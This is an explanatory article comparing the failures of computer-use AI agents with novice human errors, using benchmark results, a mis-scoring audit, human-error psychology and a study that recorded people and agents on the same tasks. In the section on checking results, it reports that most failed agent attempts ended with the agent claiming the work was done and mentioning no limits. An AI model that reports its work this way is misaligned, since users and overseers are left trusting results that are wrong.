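# Whether computer-use agents fail like inexperienced people or in ways of their own

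## How computer-use agents work and how their failures are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. It is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text. Companies sell these agents for everyday office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of one of these models, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

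The agents still fail at some of this work, sometimes in ways that would look familiar to anyone who has taught a beginner, such as clicking the button next to the right one. Other failures would look unfamiliar, such as clicking where a moving window was a few seconds earlier. What can be inferred from a failure depends partly on how closely agents resemble beginners. No known study has given both groups the same tasks, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies of agents, novices and skilled users. It also needs a precise definition of failure.

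### One small task, step by step

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives a small example of a task. A spreadsheet lists the sales of paper, ink and tape in May and June, with a total for May but none for June. The instruction is to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save.

The agent works in a loop. A program called the harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model generates some reasoning, for instance that 130, 52 and 18 add up to 200, and then an action in a fixed format, such as a click at the point 210 pixels across and 237 down. The harness performs the click and takes another screenshot. Next the model sends the keys "200" and Enter, and Excel saves the file automatically. The model then calls a "finish" command, and a script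 opens the saved file to check that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed. The recorded sequence of screens and actions is called the trajectory.

Longer tasks repeat the same cycle hundreds of times. In the runs analysed in *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clicks made up 27.4% of all actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. Some harnesses also let the model issue several actions in one turn. With that option, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 103 turns per task instead of about 190. However, the later actions in a batch are based on a screenshot that the earlier ones may have made out of date.

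Each part of the cycle can fail. Perception fails if, for example, the model misreads 130 as 180 and then enters the wrong number in the right place. Such misreadings are now the main source of errors among strong agents in familiar software. Artificial Analysis gave models 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the best scored 98%. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models it audited, while five models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving.

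Grounding means turning an intention such as "select C5" into the right place on the screen. A click one row too low puts the correct number into the wrong cell. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaker model MiniMax M3 trying to close a window and missing the button. In that study, 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks advanced the part of the task they were aimed at, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Dragging was harder even for Opus, at 74.3%. These figures measure aim only roughly, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also makes no progress. ScreenSpot-Pro tests aim more directly, since a model only has to locate targets in dense professional interfaces. OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% on that test for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

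An agent that works from screenshots can miss a target it located correctly, because the screen can change while the model is still generating its answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a booking site on which an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent picks out the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

The remaining weak points lie further from the eye and hand:

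- **Knowledge of the program.** An agent may search for a Save button in a version of Excel that saves automatically, or leave a cell without pressing a key that commits the entry.
- **Memory of the task.** Three actions leave little to lose. Over 300, a condition in the instruction or a figure from an early document can drop out of the model's working record.
- **Checking the result.** The last screenshot shows whether C5 holds 200, but nothing forces the model to compare it with the instruction before it calls "finish". Of 400 finished attempts that lost points in Artificial Analysis' test, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limit.

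### Two benchmarks, one short and one long

Most figures on agents' success come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common method of grading. The best known for desktop work is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in real programs. For each task, a configuration file puts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, into a fixed starting state with the right files and windows open. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps. A script then collects the resulting files or settings, and an evaluation function compares them with what the task required, regardless of the steps the agent took. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often break because of network problems, so the project allows results on the other 361.

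These tasks are short. Yuan and colleagues put the median human time at roughly two minutes and the average agent run at about 30 steps. In 2024, people solved 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent solved 12.24%. Xie and colleagues attributed the agents' failures mainly to poor grounding and not knowing how to operate the programs. They did not break down the human figure by computer experience, so it cannot be used as a beginner's score.

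The gap closed within two years. In July 2025 the team repaired faulty tasks and reissued the set as OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on that version the same month, according to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the results kept by the agent vendor Yutori. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. In August a system from the Chinese company Shizai Intelligence took first place with 90.2%, according to Zhao Shinan's *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (2026). The human score of 72% predates the repairs, so it is not strictly comparable with these results. A near-perfect score also has a modest meaning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes it to show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux environments.

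OSWorld 2.0, which appeared in June 2026, has much longer tasks. Its 108 workflows would take a skilled user a median of about 1.6 hours, an estimate based on the timings of two annotators per task. How long they would take a novice is unknown. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the reimbursement rules, matching receipts in an email account against bank charges, and finding an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can change the requirements partway through, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

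Grading in OSWorld 2.0 is finer than in the older benchmark, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per workflow. Epoch AI explains the two scores based on these checkpoints. Full completion, or binary accuracy, is the share of workflows in which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed per workflow. At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. By early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%.

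Taken together, the two scores give a little more information than either alone. A completed workflow contributes 100% to the partial score, so the average over the unfinished ones follows by subtraction:

(77.67 − 44.33) / (100 − 44.33) ≈ 60%

The same calculation gives about 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer agent finishes more workflows and gets further in those it does not finish. A typical failure on this benchmark is therefore a long piece of work with something missing or wrong, often because the agent lost track of a constraint or guessed when it should have asked.

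The 44.33% is probably a lower bound for the best current models, since the leaderboard has no entry for newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But the same leaderboard has a second row for Claude Opus 5, also at maximum effort, with 31.43%. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, warns that OSWorld 2.0 scores come from different releases, graders and step limits, and such differences may well explain the 13-point gap. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared with these scores because it is a partial score on the subset of workflows that run without internet access. Claude Opus 5 has 70.2% on that measure.

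### When a recorded failure is not an agent's error

A benchmark records a failure whenever its checker does not find the expected result. The agent may have made an error, but it may also have found a valid solution that the checker's author did not foresee, or the task may have been impossible.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. In July 2026 they drew 150 trajectories marked "fail" from the public records of five benchmarks, 57 from OSWorld and the rest from four sets of web tasks. Two AI models from different companies judged every trajectory from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

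Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), including 10 of the 57 on OSWorld. Faulty checkers accounted for errors in 10.7% of all verdicts, and broken tasks for errors in 4.7%. In one web task, the checker rejected the agent's correct list of five book recommendations. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another task, the agent encountered a CAPTCHA while searching for a restaurant.

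The share of verdicts judged wrong depends on the reviewer. On the cases that all four reviewers saw, it ranged from 7.7% for one of the AI models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The problem also tends to grow as agents improve, because bad tasks stay in the set while genuine failures become rarer. Suppose ten of OSWorld's 361 tasks graded every agent as failing, regardless of what it did. At the 2024 success rate, those ten would make up about 3% of all recorded failures. At a 90.2% success rate, they would make up more than a quarter of the roughly 35 failures left. Anyone studying a strong agent's errors therefore has to remove the wrongly recorded failures first.

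After removing the wrong verdicts and five unclear cases, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. They classified each by the earliest fault that caused the attempt to fail, not by the most visible symptom.

| Where the attempt first went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and reading of the instruction | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
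| Outside these groups | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |

The most common type of failure was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 29.5% of the genuine failures. In one business-software task, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Inaccurate clicking was much less common.

The order of the top two groups is less certain. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent has no other approach to try, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but does not detect that its action had no effect. The two can look identical from outside. The AI judges agreed fairly well on whether a verdict was right (kappa 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on the cause of a failure (0.41). The web trajectories are also dated, since they come from a collection published in 2025 and today's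 agents are much stronger.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of errors in runs marked "pass". Such errors do occur, and a checker that looks only at the final state misses those made along the way. Wang and colleagues split 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals and judged progress step by step. They found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed a task's subgoals but also spent more than 50 steps on actions irrelevant to any of them. A final-state check would record a clean success, though someone watching a new colleague work this way would probably call it floundering.

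### What an error profile contains

A success rate, even a corrected one, doesn't give enough information to compare agents with people. Two users who each fail 20 tasks out of 100 may fail the same 20 or have none in common. One may fail the same tasks on every attempt while the other fails a different set each day, and a hint may help only one of them.

It is useful to compare agents and inexperienced people by their error profiles, or patterns of failure. An error profile covers the kinds of error a user makes, the tasks where they occur, how consistent they are when the user repeats a task, and how they change with help or training. Similarity in one of these aspects does not establish similarity in the others. For example, an agent may misclick much as a beginner does but fail on tasks that beginners find trivial.

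Two rival explanations of agents' failures use such profiles as evidence. According to the first, errors like a beginner's indicate a skill gap, meaning that the agent lacks knowledge or practice that instruction or training could supply. According to the second, strange or inconsistent errors indicate shallow competence, meaning that the agent succeeds by relying on familiar patterns without understanding the task, so small changes make it fail.

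## What inexperienced people get wrong at a computer

Both explanations assume something about how beginners fail. Psychologists who watched office workers in the early 1990s found that beginners made about as many errors overall as experienced workers. The beginners differed in knowing less about the software and taking longer to correct an error. Some common kinds of error even depend on practice.

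### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists often classify an error by comparing what a person did with what they meant to do. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separates slips from lapses, in which the person forgets a step or an intention, and from mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

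Filling in a June sales total can involve a slip, a lapse or a mistake. A user who means to click cell C5 but clicks C6 makes a slip. A user who enters the total, answers the phone and then closes the file without saving has a lapse. A user who wrongly believes that the June total should include May sales, and types everything correctly while adding up both columns, makes a mistake.

Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't, applies a bad rule, or neglects a good one. Copying the May formula into the June column usually works, but if the formula contains fixed cell references, the copy shows the May total again. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no rule for a new situation and has to improvise. Someone who has never used a spreadsheet might type "paper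 + ink + tape" into a cell and expect a number to appear. Reason considers errors certain in such situations, where people usually find the answer by trial and error.

Researchers who study office work call an error that comes from not knowing the software or the procedure a "knowledge error." Errors of habit come from knowing a routine well. Norman gives the example of a driver who means to stop at the fish shop on the way home from the university. The route to the shop is nearly the same as the route home, so the driver has to remember the detour at one junction. A driver who is thinking of something else there may follow the familiar route and arrive home without the fish. Norman calls this a capture error. At a computer, an employee who archives twenty messages every morning may archive the one she meant to forward.

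Norman's explanation is that a practised action needs little supervision. Once a person has formed the intention, the movements follow largely on their own, except at a few points where the person has to choose. This frees attention for other things, but a stronger routine can then take over at one of those points. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of this kind, and calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". A beginner who still has to search for the archive button is unlikely to press it out of habit.

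Some errors are harder to classify. Norman describes an experimental text editor that treated the same keys as text in one mode and as commands in another. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. Norman calls this a mode error and counts it as a slip, although the user typed the intended word and was wrong about which mode the editor was in. An experienced user could make this error through inattention, and a beginner could make it because nobody had explained that the editor had modes.

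Classifying an error requires some evidence of what the person was thinking. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, and for the about 200 he had collected himself, he tried to get a record of the person's thoughts at the time. Such a collection is useful for finding kinds of error but poor for estimating how common they are, because people report the errors they notice and find interesting. Agents' failures are similarly hard to classify. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the AI judges agreed much better on whether an agent had failed than on why.

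### Experts make errors too

The best evidence on how experience changes errors in ordinary computer work comes from German offices. For *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work* (1992), Prümper, Zapf and colleagues observed 174 clerical workers from 12 companies during their normal working day. They measured expertise in three ways: how long people had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how much time they spent at a computer each day.

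Someone who has entered invoices in the same program for ten years is an expert by the first of these measures and close to a novice by the second. The results depended on which measure the researchers used. When they grouped the workers statistically, they found four groups instead of two: beginners, occasional users, frequent users and general users. An agent would fit none of these groups well, because it may have seen text about thousands of programs but practiced with only a few.

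Experts did not make fewer errors than novices, except for knowledge errors. They did spend less time dealing with the errors they made.

People with more skill may make as many errors as beginners because they do more, or harder, work in the same time. An experiment on typing shows how large the effect of speed can be. Grudin's *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* compared six professional typists with beginners from high-school typing classes. The beginners had an error rate of 3.2%, while the professionals' rates ranged from 0.4% to 1.9%. But the beginners typed only about 20 words a minute, and the professionals typed between 61 and 90.

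Multiplying speed by error rate gives the number of errors per minute. If the rates refer to keystrokes, with five to a word, the beginners made about 3.2 errors a minute:

20 × 5 × 0.032 = 3.2

The same calculation gives an average of about 3.7 for the professionals, with individuals between 1.2 and 7.2. An observer sitting next to them for an hour would therefore have counted roughly as many errors by the professionals as by the beginners. This shows that an error count means little without knowing how much work the person did, though it does not prove that speed explains the office result, since Prümper and colleagues observed people doing different jobs. Agents and people can differ greatly in speed, so a comparison between them should use errors per action or per task.

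Beginners and professionals also made different kinds of typing errors. Wrong letters made up 75% of the beginners' errors. The professionals varied a great deal, but their most common error overall was an extra letter, usually because one finger had struck two keys. Beginners were also more likely to press the mirror-image key with the other hand, which accounted for 16% of their wrong letters and 4% of the professionals'.

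In Grudin's video recordings, beginning typists sometimes hit the key next to the right one because they had chosen the wrong finger and moved it accurately. Grudin examined 44 cases in which the neighbouring key normally belongs to a different finger, and in 42 of them the beginner hit it with that finger. A click on the button next to the right one may likewise come from picking the wrong button or from poor aim, and the pointer's final position does not reveal which.

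### Recovering from an error

Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993), in *Error handling in office work with computers*, studied what happens after an error. They observed 198 clerical employees in 11 companies and seven small firms, and analysed 1,155 errors that two independent raters had classified the same way. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors, and those who spent more time on this tended to show more signs of emotional strain.

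Although most of the work was routine, employees needed support with more than 11% of the 1,155 errors. They turned to colleagues, advisory services, manuals, or the program's own help and menus. They dealt with the large majority of errors without such support, so ordinary competent users regularly make errors but usually know how to recover from them.

How someone recovers from errors is a better sign of inexperience than how many errors they make. An expert who deletes the wrong paragraph presses the undo key and continues. A beginner may not notice the deletion, or may not know that the program can reverse it. The same slip takes the expert a second to fix and the beginner several minutes. Missing knowledge can slow recovery even when it did not cause the error.

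The same research group carried out both studies in German offices at about the same time, and the samples may overlap, so the studies do not independently confirm each other. The software is also more than thirty years old. Programs now save automatically and can often restore earlier versions, so some errors may take less time to handle. Cloud storage and shared documents have probably created new gaps in users' knowledge. The 10% figure is therefore not a suitable benchmark for today's users, let alone for agents. The distinction between making an error and recovering from it is probably less dated.

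### Forgetting the last step

People who know a procedure well still leave out parts of it. In *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied omissions like taking cash from a machine and leaving the bank card behind. They call this a post-completion error, because the person forgets a step that comes after achieving the main goal. In office work, people make the same kind of error when they finish writing and then close a document without saving it or send an email without the attachment.

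Byrne and Bovair reproduced the error with a computer game. Players had to switch on a tracking device, destroy an enemy ship and then switch the device off again. Some also had to remember letters while they played. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) gives the results. Players with a large working memory, which is the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, forgot the last step about 15% of the time when they had little else to remember. Players with a small working memory who also had to remember letters forgot it about 75% of the time. Byrne and Bovair argue that once the ship is gone, players hold the remaining step only weakly in memory, and forget it when they have a lot else to remember.

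Li and colleagues had 35 students operate a simulated doughnut machine in a fixed sequence of about 20 steps, ending with cleaning the machine. At certain points, a 75-second arithmetic task interrupted them on screen. The students forgot to clean the machine significantly more often when the interruption came just before that step than when it came earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that completing each step reminds people of the next one, and that an interruption just before the last step removes that reminder.

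Practice reduces the error but does not reliably remove it. In one later experiment with the tracking game, praise, criticism and retraining had no detectable benefit beyond practice alone. The error disappeared only when a changed procedure required players to switch off the device before they could complete the main goal. In another experiment, a signal right before the last step also eliminated the error, while a reminder earlier in the game had no reliable effect.

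A forgotten final step is therefore a poor sign of a novice. An agent that completes a form without saving it resembles a person who forgot, but it may have lacked the knowledge that the form needed saving. People forget the step only some of the time, so repeated attempts help separate the two explanations. An agent that never saves in that program probably lacks the knowledge. If it usually saves but fails to when the task is long or an unexpected window appears, the failure looks more like a human lapse, although the agent's mechanism may still be quite different from human working memory.

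### Starting without the manual

Beginners could avoid some knowledge errors by reading the instructions, but they often don't. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described this pattern in *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), which drew on studies of people learning to use word processors. Someone who opens a word processor to write a letter would save time over the following weeks by reading the manual first, but that would delay the letter, so they start typing and try things out. Carroll and Rosson saw this as a reasonable choice for someone with work to finish, rather than as laziness or stupidity, although its long-term effect is unfortunate.

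They connected it with a second tendency, interpreting a new program through what one already knows. Someone used to a typewriter expects the space bar to move harmlessly along a line, but in a word processor set to overwrite existing text, it erases every character it passes. Prior knowledge helps the learner start quickly, but it also leads to confident errors where the new machine differs from the old one.

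Neither tendency disappears with experience. Carroll and Rosson also described experienced users who kept using a slow method because it worked and learning a better one would interrupt their work. Reluctance to read therefore helps explain why beginners continue to know little about a program, but it does not clearly distinguish them from experienced users.

A person can choose not to open a manual, but an agent's model receives whatever text the harness passes to it. The closest equivalents in agents are disregarding a condition in the instructions and continuing to try things when a help page is one click away. Only the second has much in common with what an impatient beginner does, because in the first case the agent has already received the information.

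### Wrong rules that learners follow faithfully

Some learners' errors look random but follow a rule. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, studied schoolchildren's arithmetic and concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. A common wrong rule in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top. Applied to 15300 − 9522, the rule works like this:

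| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper number | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower number | | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pupil's answer | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The pupil writes 14222, but the correct answer is 5778. The pupil does each subtraction accurately but never borrows. When a problem requires no borrowing, such as 386 − 142, the pupil gets the correct answer, 244, by the same rule. A teacher who sees this mixture of right and wrong answers may easily conclude that the pupil is careless.

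One boy's teacher believed for much of a school year that he did arithmetic at random. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. When a word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17 and 3 for 2 + 1, which gave him 3191 instead of 4803. Because he had done the sum on scratch paper, the teacher saw only the result and decided that he had trouble with word problems as well.

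Finding the rule behind someone's errors takes varied evidence. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers had to work out the faulty rule of a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5. They guessed that the pupil had added 7 and 5 to get 12, added the digits of 12 to get 3 for the units column, and left the 1 in the tens column. They tried a few similar problems and concluded that they were right. Their rule would give 51 for 21 + 39, but the pupil answered 15, and then answered 21 to 51 + 1707. Adding every digit in the problem gives all three of the pupil's answers. A single failed trajectory leaves the same kind of uncertainty about an agent, and ten more attempts at very similar tasks may not reduce it by much.

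*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) defined a bug as a precisely specified wrong version of a procedure. To count as a bug, it had to reproduce all of a pupil's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. By then the research group had analysed several thousand pupils' tests. Pupils also made errors that followed no rule, which Brown and VanLehn compared to slips.

They also proposed that bugs begin when a pupil reaches a step he cannot carry out, such as borrowing from a zero, because he never learned how or has forgotten. A computer program would typically stop there, but the pupil improvises a way around the step and continues, for example by taking the smaller digit from the larger. People can do the same with office software. Someone who cannot find the command for centring a heading may press the space bar until the heading looks centred, and do so in every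 document from then on.

Wrong rules applied consistently explain only some of learners' errors. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, point out that programs designed to diagnose subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Subtraction is also unusually easy to study this way, because it has few steps and each answer leaves a visible trace in digits. A person can complete an office task in many more ways. People probably apply wrong rules in office tasks too, but the arithmetic studies cannot show how often.

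### A checklist for comparing agents with novices

Researchers can look for the features below in agents' trajectories. They should measure recovery in actions as well as minutes, since a fast agent can waste fifty steps in less time than a person needs for five. The studies also don't settle whether some agent errors resemble those of novices. The agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times recovered badly, as novices tend to, but the office studies measured the time people spent on errors and do not establish that beginners repeat a useless action in this way.

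| Feature | What it suggests in a person | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from not knowing the program or procedure | Inexperience | Prümper and colleagues: 174 office workers, but old software |
| Slow recovery from errors | Inexperience | Prümper and colleagues: same sample and old software |
| Many wrong letters for the amount typed | Inexperience at the keyboard | Grudin: only six professionals, old keyboards |
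| The same wrong rule wherever it applies | Incomplete learning | Brown and VanLehn: thousands of pupils' tests, but in arithmetic |
| Trying things out before reading, and carrying over old habits | Common in beginners, but also found in experienced users | Carroll and Rosson: old word processors |
| Needing help with some errors | Normal office work | Brodbeck and colleagues: 198 employees, but old software |
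| Forgetting a step after reaching the goal | A lapse that skilled people also make | Li and colleagues: a small sample of 35 students and an artificial task |
| A familiar routine replacing the intended action | Practice | Norman and Reason: mainly collected incidents, many from outside computing |
| A high number of errors | Little, unless the amount of work is known | Prümper and colleagues: old software; Grudin: small sample |

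The first two features deserve the most weight for office tasks, because Prümper and colleagues compared novices with experts in ordinary computer work. Even an agent that always clicks accurately meaningfully resembles a novice if it shows both features.

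## People and agents recorded on the same tasks

To look for those two features in agents, researchers need detailed recordings of people and agents doing the same tasks, including what each does after an error. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) provides such recordings for sixteen people and two AI models attempting 60 everyday tasks. Half of the people were blind or had low vision, because the researchers wanted to know how well agents cope with the conditions under which blind and low-vision people use computers. None of the sixteen was a beginner, so the recordings can show how agents' failures differ from those of experienced people, and whether those differences make agents resemble novices.

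### Sixty tasks on a Windows laptop

The researchers took the tasks from help articles and user forums, and adapted 15 of them from OSWorld. Participants had to add a ten-inch frying pan to an online shopping cart, turn a PowerPoint slide upright, export Word documents to PDF, and copy talking points from Word into the notes of a presentation. The instructions described the result but not how to reach it. Participants could search the web for help and had about eight minutes per attempt. A recorder captured every click and keystroke, the active window, and a video of the screen.

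The sighted participants had used computers for 13 to 28 years and the blind and low-vision participants for 10 to 25. Years of use is only one of the three measures of expertise that Prümper and colleagues distinguished, and someone with twenty years' experience may never have made a chart. Still, all sixteen participants browsed the web and edited documents in their daily lives. The blind and low-vision participants worked entirely by keyboard with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud.

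The two models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the best general-purpose model on OSWorld, and Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller, weaker open model. Each attempted every task once with mouse and keyboard, once with the keyboard alone, and once with an enlarged view that showed only part of the desktop. The keyboard-only agent still saw the whole screen and could not use the screen reader's output, so its situation was quite unlike a blind person's. The researchers judged the agents' recordings by hand, which avoids the false failures that faulty checking scripts produce in other benchmarks.

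| User | Success | Time per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds | 73 |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds | 211 |

Sighted people failed only 4 of their 480 attempts, while Sonnet with mouse and keyboard failed 13 of 60. Sonnet's 78% success rate is within the range of the individual blind and low-vision participants, who succeeded on between 72% and 90% of the tasks. Because Sonnet attempted each of the 60 tasks only once, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 66% to 87%. The data are enough to conclude that it did worse than the sighted group, but not that it did worse than the blind and low-vision group. Qwen completed 20% of the tasks with mouse and keyboard and none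 in the other two conditions.

All eight blind and low-vision participants failed a task that involved recording a selected part of the screen, because it required complicated keyboard shortcuts they did not know. All eight sighted participants completed it by dragging the mouse. So people with decades of experience can still make knowledge errors, which indicate inexperience with a particular program or procedure rather than with computers in general.

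### Sorting the agents' failures

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues described the failures that recurred in the agents' recordings but did not count them, so the failures can be sorted by kind but not by how common they were.

| Agent's failure | Nearest human error | Sign of inexperience? |
|---|---|---|
| Not reaching a control buried in a submenu | Knowledge error | Yes, with that program |
| Starting again instead of repairing an error | Slow recovery | Yes |
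| Leaving out the final Save or Apply | Post-completion error | Weak, since skilled people do it too |
| Typing into the wrong window | Mode error | Weak, since skilled people do it too |
| Stopping once it had found the file | Forgotten intention | Unclear |
| Clicking at coordinates meant for a different view | None | No |

An agent and a person failed most alike when the control they needed was buried in the interface. Sonnet often failed when it had to choose a theme in PowerPoint's Design gallery, change a setting on a second-level page, or open a media player menu hidden behind an overlay. It clicked near the control without reaching it. One sighted participant, who had used computers for 23 years, failed in much the same way. He knew that PowerPoint could turn a slide upright, looked for the command under "Layout", and searched for it with Ctrl+F. It was under "Design", then "Slide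 Size", then "Custom Slide Size". Such failures were rare among sighted people, who tried a right-click menu or looked through nearby icons when a familiar route did not work.

The keyboard-only agent recovered badly from its errors. After a wrong action, it often replayed a long sequence of navigation steps or started the task again. Blind and low-vision participants usually selected the right item or redid the last step, and continued from there. Slow recovery is one of the better signs of inexperience, so the agent resembles a novice in this respect, but no study here establishes that beginners tend to start over.

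Blind participants also checked their work more than sighted ones did. They waited for the screen reader to finish and often repeated an action to confirm its result. Sighted participants rarely did this because they could see the result immediately. An agent that doesn't repeat actions to confirm them therefore behaves as sighted people do, but it also misses errors that a sighted person would see.

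In all three conditions, the agent repeatedly left out the last step. For example, it opened the dialog for exporting a PDF without pressing "Save", or changed a setting without pressing "Apply". People make this error too, particularly when they have a lot to remember, but these tasks took a sighted person only a minute and a half on average. Even if all four of the sighted group's failures had been this error, its rate would have been below 1%. The agent seems to omit the last step in situations where people seldom do. With only one attempt recorded per task, we cannot tell whether an omission was a lapse or a lack of knowledge.

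Typing into the wrong window resembles Norman's example of a text editor with two modes. After a dialog box appeared, the keyboard-only agent often kept sending keys that would have been right in a different program. Blind participants regularly checked which window was active before typing. The agent's instructions required a new screenshot before and after each action, so the screenshots probably showed which window was active.

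The last failure that looks human is harder to classify. Every attempt began with all programs closed, and the keyboard-only agent had to work hard to find the right document. On many tasks, it found the document and then stopped without finishing the task. A person who did this would probably have forgotten why they wanted the file. The agent still had its instruction, so ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest that the agent treated finding the file as the goal.

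Qwen failed every keyboard-only task, mainly because it kept pressing Alt+Tab to look for the program it needed. That shortcut switches between open windows, and the program was probably not open. A beginner could make the same mistake. Most people would presumably open the Start menu after a few attempts, but the study included no one inexperienced enough to test that.

Sonnet also did things few beginners could do. It often finished tasks by typing commands at the command prompt, for example to compress a folder, where people opened the folder and looked through its menus. But when it worked with the mouse and keyboard, it never used shortcuts and almost never dragged anything. This combination of a system administrator's knowledge and a beginner's habits would be odd in a person.

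### Errors in carrying out an action

Qwen's failures with the enlarged view have no obvious human counterpart. The model kept producing coordinates for the full desktop when it should have produced coordinates for the enlarged part in front of it. Suppose the view enlarges everything by half and begins 600 pixels from the desktop's left edge. A button 900 pixels across the full desktop then appears 450 pixels across the view:

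(900 − 600) × 1.5 = 450

An agent that clicks at 900 misses by 450 pixels. It will miss other buttons by other amounts, so the clicks may look random to someone who does not know the rule. The error resembles the schoolchildren's subtraction bugs in this respect. But a person with a magnifier watches the pointer move and corrects its course, so they would notice before clicking that it was off by a third of the screen. The error may also be poor evidence about Qwen's knowledge of Windows, since a harness that converted the coordinates correctly could remove it without changing the model.

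More ordinary misclicks can also come from choosing the wrong place to click. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded demonstrations in professional desktop programs, people judged 576 actions that a 32-billion-parameter model proposed across 49 tasks. They accepted clicks that were slightly off but still hit the right button. The share of correct actions averaged 56.2% per task and ranged from 0% to 100%.

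Some of the typical errors were far from the target. In the drawing program Krita, the model clicked in the wrong panel. In FreeCAD, a design program, it confused the list of objects with the toolbar, and in Inkscape it confused a menu with the tools at the side. More precise clicking would not have prevented any of these errors. They resemble those of Grudin's beginners, who moved the wrong finger accurately, but only in outcome. A beginner in FreeCAD may not know what the toolbar is for, while a model may be able to describe it correctly and still select a point in the wrong part of the image.

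None of these studies gives a misclick rate for people on the same tasks. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded every click but did not count how many actions people and agents spent recovering from errors, leaving that to future work. It is therefore unknown whether agents misclick more often than people or correct their misclicks less often.

### Comparing recordings at four levels

Two recordings can look very different even if the users did the same thing, such as when one person clicks "Save" and another presses Ctrl+S. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing such recordings, called Multi-level Action Parsing (MAP). The researchers applied it to 30 of the 60 tasks, using recordings of all sixteen people and of Sonnet in two setups, one with mouse and keyboard and one with the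 keyboard alone.

MAP describes each recording at four levels. For someone who fills in the June total in a spreadsheet, the description might be:

- **Operations:** a click, three number keys and Enter.
- **Functions and consequences:** selecting a cell, which makes it active, and typing, which puts text in it.
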